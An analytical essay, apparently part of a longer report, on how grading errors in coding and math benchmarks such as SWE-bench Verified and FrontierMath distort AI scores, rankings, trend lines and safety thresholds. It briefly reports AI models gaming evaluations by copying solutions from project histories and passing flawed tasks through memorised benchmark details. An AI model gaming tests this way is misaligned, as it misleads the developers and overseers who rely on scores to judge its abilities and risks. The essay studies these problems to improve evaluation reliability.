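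| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 questions | All | About 26% of the text-only questions | Too low |

On SWE-bench Verified, the audit that started from failures found scores too low, and the audits that started from passes found them too high. These results were almost inevitable given the items each audit chose to check.

Suppose a model writes correct patches for 350 of 500 tasks. The tests wrongly reject 35 of these patches and wrongly accept 30 of the 150 incorrect ones. The model passes 345 tasks and scores 69%, one point below its true accuracy of 70%. If auditors check only the 155 failures, they find the 35 correct patches and raise the score to 76%. If they check only the 345 passes, they find the 30 incorrect patches and lower it to 63%. Even when the auditors make no mistakes, either check leaves the score much further from the true accuracy, because it corrects only one of two kinds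 of error that had nearly cancelled out.

Removing suspicious tasks can cause a similar bias. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues gave their auditing tool the logs and test results of agents on SWE-bench Verified, then recalculated the leaderboard without the tasks it flagged. The two leading agents' scores rose from 79.2% to 84.1% when tasks flagged for major faults were removed, and to 90.8% when tasks flagged for minor faults were removed too. The published percentages suggest that this removed about 100 tasks in total, and that the leaders had solved about a third of them, compared with nine in ten of the rest.

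Faulty tests would produce this pattern, but so would an auditing tool that treats agents' failures on hard tasks as evidence of faults. The researchers found that the tool also flagged many tasks that agents had passed, sometimes more than it did without the logs. It therefore probably wasn't just flagging failures, though they may still have influenced its results. A manual check confirmed 23 of 25 major faults, so the rise to 84.1% is better supported than the rise to 90.8%.

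### Why the bias can change direction

The score formula from the first section implies that errors raise a model's score when its true accuracy is below p/(n + p) and lower it when its true accuracy is above that. On FrontierMath, p is close to zero, so the errors lowered the score of any model that could solve a reasonable number of problems.

On SWE-bench Verified, it is less certain whether grading errors raise or lower scores. If the 16.4% of tasks that OpenAI judged faulty reject every correct fix and the others reject none, then n, the share of correct fixes rejected, is about 0.16. The two studies of passing patches imply that p, the share of wrong fixes accepted, is about 0.13 or 0.36. With the lower p, scores are too high when true accuracy is below 45% and too low when it is above. With the higher p, that threshold is 69%. A model with a true accuracy of 60% would score 56% with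 the lower p and 65% with the higher. For much of the benchmark's history, it is therefore unclear whether the leading scores were too high or too low.

The formula treats n as fixed, but n fell on this benchmark as models got better at meeting requirements that the task text doesn't state. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 of the 500 tasks in Vals AI's run, so the tests wrongly rejected at most 15 of its patches, or 3% of the benchmark. If 5% of its 485 passing patches are wrong, about 24 of its passes are undeserved. Its score is therefore more likely to be too high than too low. The two studies of passing patches covered only agents that scored below 80%, so the share of wrong patches among Opus 5's passes is unknown.

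### When errors change the ranking

According to Backlist, correcting FrontierMath raised GPT-5.4 Pro's score on Tiers 1–3 by 32 points but left the order of the models broadly similar. *SWE-ABS* lowered scores by less, 14.6 points on average, but changed the rank of all 30 agents.

One reason is that the two benchmarks have different kinds of errors. A wrong reference answer causes the grader to reject every correct solution to that problem, whichever model wrote it. If such errors are spread evenly across problems, every model loses about the same share of the problems it can solve. Low-coverage tests catch some wrong patches and miss others, so their effect depends on the kinds of mistakes an agent makes. A judge's errors can also favor some models, as Gemini 3 Pro's two ranks on Omni-MATH-2 showed.

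A more important reason is probably that the 30 agents' original scores were so close. Yu and colleagues also regraded the same agents with the added tests from *UTBoost*. The added tests rejected fewer than 1% of the passing patches, but 24 agents still changed rank. The number of rank changes is therefore a poor measure of how serious the errors are.

The number of solved tasks that each agent lost is more informative. If every passing patch had the same 19.8% chance of failing the *SWE-ABS* tests, an agent would lose about 73 tasks on average. By chance alone, the largest and smallest losses among 30 agents would typically differ by about 31 tasks. The actual losses ranged from 53 to 92, a difference of 39. The agents probably do differ in how often their passing patches are wrong, but chance could explain much of the spread.

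Wang, Bianchi and colleagues found a similar reshuffling. After they removed all flagged tasks, one agent rose eight places and another fell eight. But fourth and fifteenth place were then only 0.8 points apart, or about three tasks.

Replacing a whole benchmark can have a larger effect. Codex with GPT-5.5 had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro but between 64 and 84 on the other tests in Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents. The Decoder reports that when the firm replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE, Codex's overall score rose from 65 to 76, and it passed Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. Artificial Analysis made the change because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Copying may therefore have raised some models' ranks in the old index, but the change in rank doesn't measure how much, because DeepSWE also has different tasks.

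### Thirty agents in two or three groups

Even perfect grading would not have reliably ranked the top agents on SWE-bench Verified. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) analyzed the official leaderboard as of July 30, 2026, treating every test verdict as correct. The two leading agents had each solved 396 tasks. The entries date from 2023 to 2025, so they don't include the models that later scored above 90%.

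The researchers compared agents with *McNemar's test*, which ignores tasks that both agents solved or both failed. If the agents are equally good, each should win about half of the remaining tasks. Neighbors in the top thirty disagreed on a median of 61 tasks, and their scores differed by a median of one task. With 61 disagreements, one agent would have to win at least 39 to 22, a lead of 17 tasks or 3.4 points, for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

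None of the 29 pairs of agents ranked next to each other came close to a statistically significant difference. Even for the pair with the clearest difference, two equally good agents would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time.

Some of the thirty agents are still better than others. Of the 435 possible pairs, 194 differed significantly, or 41 after correcting for the number of comparisons. Liu and colleagues sorted the agents into three groups of 8, 12 and 10, or two groups with the correction. On the full SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks and a much wider range of scores, the same test found significant differences in 14 of 23 pairs of neighbors in the ranking.

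The top of the Verified leaderboard is hard to rank because the agents solve mostly the same tasks. The top ten all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 distinguish them. Keeping only the 209 tasks that divided the top twenty widened the spread of the top thirty from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but the test still could not separate any agents with adjacent ranks. Separating a typical pair near the top would take an estimated 26,000 tasks of the same kind.

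The result also can't be read as a ranking of models, because each entry combines a model with a scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 tasks depending on the scaffold, a range of 29.8 percentage points.

More tasks would reduce *sampling noise*, the uncertainty from testing agents on a limited number of tasks, but would not remove a grading error that favors one agent. Even with 26,000 tasks and little sampling noise, the ranking could be wrong if the tests miss one agent's typical mistakes.

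Random grading errors add noise to scores. Suppose two agents write correct patches for the same 400 tasks, and the grader randomly rejects 5% of each agent's patches. The agents' grades will then differ on about 38 tasks, although the agents are equally good. Adding tasks reduces the effect of these errors on the comparison, because they favor neither agent.

Both problems affect the best-known result of *SWE-ABS*. TRAE was 7 tasks ahead of Live-SWE-agent under the original tests and 16 behind under the stricter ones. If the two agents disagree on about as many tasks as agents next to each other in the ranking typically do, neither gap is statistically significant. TRAE's fall from first place to fifth is therefore weak evidence that it is the worse of the two agents.

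Liu and colleagues argue that faulty tasks are not the main reason the top ten fail the same 51 tasks, since annotators had estimated that these tasks would take longer than the others. But *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* flagged long tasks far more often than short ones, so the longer estimates are consistent with both difficult tasks and faulty ones. Opus 5, a later model, failed only 15 tasks in total, so it passed at least 36 of the 51.

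### Small error rates near a perfect score

Suppose two models answer 1% and 3% of a benchmark's questions incorrectly, and 2% of the reference answers are wrong. Both models lose points on nearly all the questions with wrong reference answers, so their measured error rates are about 3% and 5%. The gap is still about two points, but the second model appears to make less than twice as many errors as the first, when it actually makes three times as many.

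The ratio between two models' error rates matters when a model has to complete many steps without a mistake. A model with a 1% error rate per step completes 20 steps correctly 82% of the time, compared with 54% for a model with a 3% error rate. If grading errors raise the measured rates to 3% and 5%, the expected success rates become 54% and 36%, which underestimates both models and the gap between them.

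Comparing two models directly avoids part of this problem. In a benchmark of 500 questions, both models fail about ten because the reference answer is wrong. Counting only the questions on which their results differ excludes these, leaving roughly 5 errors for one model and 15 for the other. This shows which model is better, but someone still has to check the reference answers to find out how reliable either model is.

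Wrong reference answers can also make a model that has memorized a benchmark's reference answers score higher than one that solves every question correctly. On this benchmark, the first model would score 100% and the second 98%.

Checking the failures gets cheaper as models improve. A model that scores 97% on 500 questions leaves only 15 to examine.

### False plateaus and false progress

Errors in a benchmark can make progress seem to stop. Suppose a benchmark has 418 sound tasks and 82 whose tests reject every correct fix, which is the rough estimate for SWE-bench Verified based on OpenAI's audit. The other figures in this example are invented. Each new model has twice the previous model's odds of solving a sound task. From the fourth model on, some models also pass flawed tasks because they remember details from training.

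| Model | Sound tasks solved | Score without memory | Flawed tasks passed from memory | Score with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 63% | 0 | 63% |
| 3 | 86% | 72% | 0 | 72% |
| 4 | 92% | 77% | 20 | 81% |
| 5 | 96% | 80% | 50 | 90% |
| 6 | 98% | 82% | 75 | 97% |

Without memory, the scores level off at about 82%. Scores on any benchmark level off once models can solve nearly every task. If they level off at 98%, readers can see that the benchmark has become too easy, but at 82% they may conclude that the models can't do the remaining tasks.

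In the six months before OpenAI's February 2026 audit, the lowest failure rate on SWE-bench Verified fell by about a quarter, from 25.1% to 19.1%. But if all the passes were on the 418 sound tasks, the failure rate on those tasks fell by more than two thirds, from 10.4% to 3.2%. The true improvement was probably somewhere in between, because models had already passed some of the flawed tasks.

When GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent were among the leading models, Epoch AI estimated from many runs that existing models could solve at most 70% of FrontierMath, even with repeated attempts. It had originally estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, which would mean that most of the remaining 30% were too hard for the models. Later corrections covered 42% of the problems, so faults could have explained most or all of that 30%.

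The last column of the table shows how memory can hide the plateau. The sixth model scores almost 7 points higher than the fifth, but about 5 of those points come from remembered details, and it solves only 2% more of the sound tasks.

OpenAI concluded that improvements on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful gains in real-world ability and increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark. This seems too strong to describe the whole increase. In Vals AI's runs, GPT-5.2 solved 379 tasks and Claude Opus 5 later solved 485, or 106 more. If 31 of GPT-5.2's passes were on the 82 flawed tasks, as assumed earlier, Opus 5 passed between 36 and 51 more of the flawed tasks. The other 55 to 70 had no known flaw. Memory may have helped with some of those too, but a model can also pass a flawed task without memory, by guessing the developers' choice.

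On SWE-Bench Pro, scores rose by 57 points in eight months. According to OpenAI's reviews, faults that lower scores affect about a quarter of the tasks. Even if the first model had failed all of those tasks and the last had passed them all, more than 30 points of the increase would remain unexplained. Copying may account for some of that, but the whole rise is hard to explain without real improvement.

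Correcting a benchmark can also make models appear to improve when they haven't, if people compare scores across versions. A chart that joined the two versions of FrontierMath would show a 32-point jump for GPT-5.4 Pro, although the model had not changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) treats the corrected benchmark, which has 338 problems across all tiers, as a separate version. Epoch AI also calculated new scores for some older models, so readers can follow progress on the corrected problems alone.

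### Decisions that depend on a threshold

Developers also use benchmark scores to judge whether a model has become capable enough to be dangerous. In 2024, OpenAI described a model's ability to complete software tasks on its own as a key part of the Medium risk level for model autonomy in its Preparedness Framework. It wanted to avoid both underestimating and overestimating such abilities. In its 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI warned that flawed evaluations can distort research priorities and misrepresent safety cases, which are developers' arguments that a model is safe enough.

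Suppose a developer wants to add safeguards once a model can solve 70% of a benchmark's tasks. If the tests reject between 10% and 30% of correct solutions and accept no wrong ones, a model with this ability scores between 49% and 63%. A developer who waits for a score of 70% will act too late. If the tests reject 30% of correct solutions, even a perfect model would only just reach that score. The cautious choice is to set the threshold at 49%, the lowest score that a model able to solve 70% of the tasks might get.

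False positives have the opposite effect and may lead a developer to add safeguards before they are needed, which takes time and money but is less dangerous. But they are the more dangerous error when the decision is whether to trust a model, for example to repair security-critical software without supervision. A model that often writes wrong patches could be approved because the tests don't catch them.

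Errors in trends matter for planning. If a developer mistakes a ceiling on benchmark scores for a real slowdown, it may think it has years to prepare for an ability that models are about to acquire. If it mistakes memorization for progress, it may prepare too early for some risks, or give a model work the model can't do.

SWE-bench was only one of several evaluations OpenAI used for this risk level, and its reports on the benchmarks don't mention any safety decision that a grading error changed. Other sources of error can be much larger than grading errors. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of SWE-bench Lite with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one. If OpenAI had tested GPT-4 only with the early scaffold, the model would have looked almost incapable even with perfect grading.

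Safety benchmarks may have more faults than coding and math benchmarks. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues' tool reported major faults in 42.2% of the tasks in 22 safety and alignment benchmarks, compared with 14.1% in coding and 13.2% in math. The researchers attribute the higher rate to more complicated grading, which often relies on model judges. These counts may include false alarms, since manual checks of the tool's reports on other benchmarks found some.

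### Ganhotra's audit trail

A reader can't correct for any of these errors without knowing how common they are. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes that every leaderboard be published with an audit trail. The trail would describe how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did to prevent contamination, and how much uncertainty remains. The leaderboard would also give a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

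Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published its findings on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro without a verdict for each task, so outsiders can't check the figures of 59.4% and 30% or recalculate a model's score without the faulty tasks. The proposal also covers companies' internal benchmarks. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4, but didn't describe the tasks or how they were vetted, so outsiders can't tell whether the 4.6-point gain is a real improvement.

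An automated first check is cheap. Running the tool by Wang, Bianchi and colleagues on all of SWE-bench Verified costs about $210. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that auditing 50 complex bioinformatics tasks costs under $15. Improving tests costs more, but Yu and colleagues spent only $4.98 on each task they strengthened, or about $1,250 for 251 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

Human review is the main expense. For SWE-Bench Pro V2, engineers spent about two hours on each flagged task. At $100 an hour, checking 200 tasks would cost roughly $40,000. A company that releases leading models can easily afford this, but a university group may not. Reviewing research-level mathematics could cost far more.

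A published list of details that the tests require but the task text omits is also an answer key for the flawed tasks, and future models may learn it in training. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues mention a different risk, that companies could selectively leave out flagged tasks to raise their scores. They therefore publish the evidence for each finding and recalculate scores under fixed rules.

The first of these drawbacks is a good reason to keep a benchmark's details private while people still rely on it. In that case, the makers could publish the error rates and the audit method, and let outside reviewers inspect the tasks. The same drawback is a much weaker reason to withhold verdicts on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, because their tasks were already public and OpenAI no longer recommended either benchmark.

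An audit trail meant for correcting scores should include random samples of both passes and failures. Checking 100 of each would take about 400 hours at the pace of the SWE-Bench Pro V2 engineers. If reviewers found that 10 of the 100 passes were wrong, the true share of wrong passes could plausibly be from 5% to 18%. That range is narrow enough to reveal a large bias in a model's score, but too wide to show which of two models one point apart is better.
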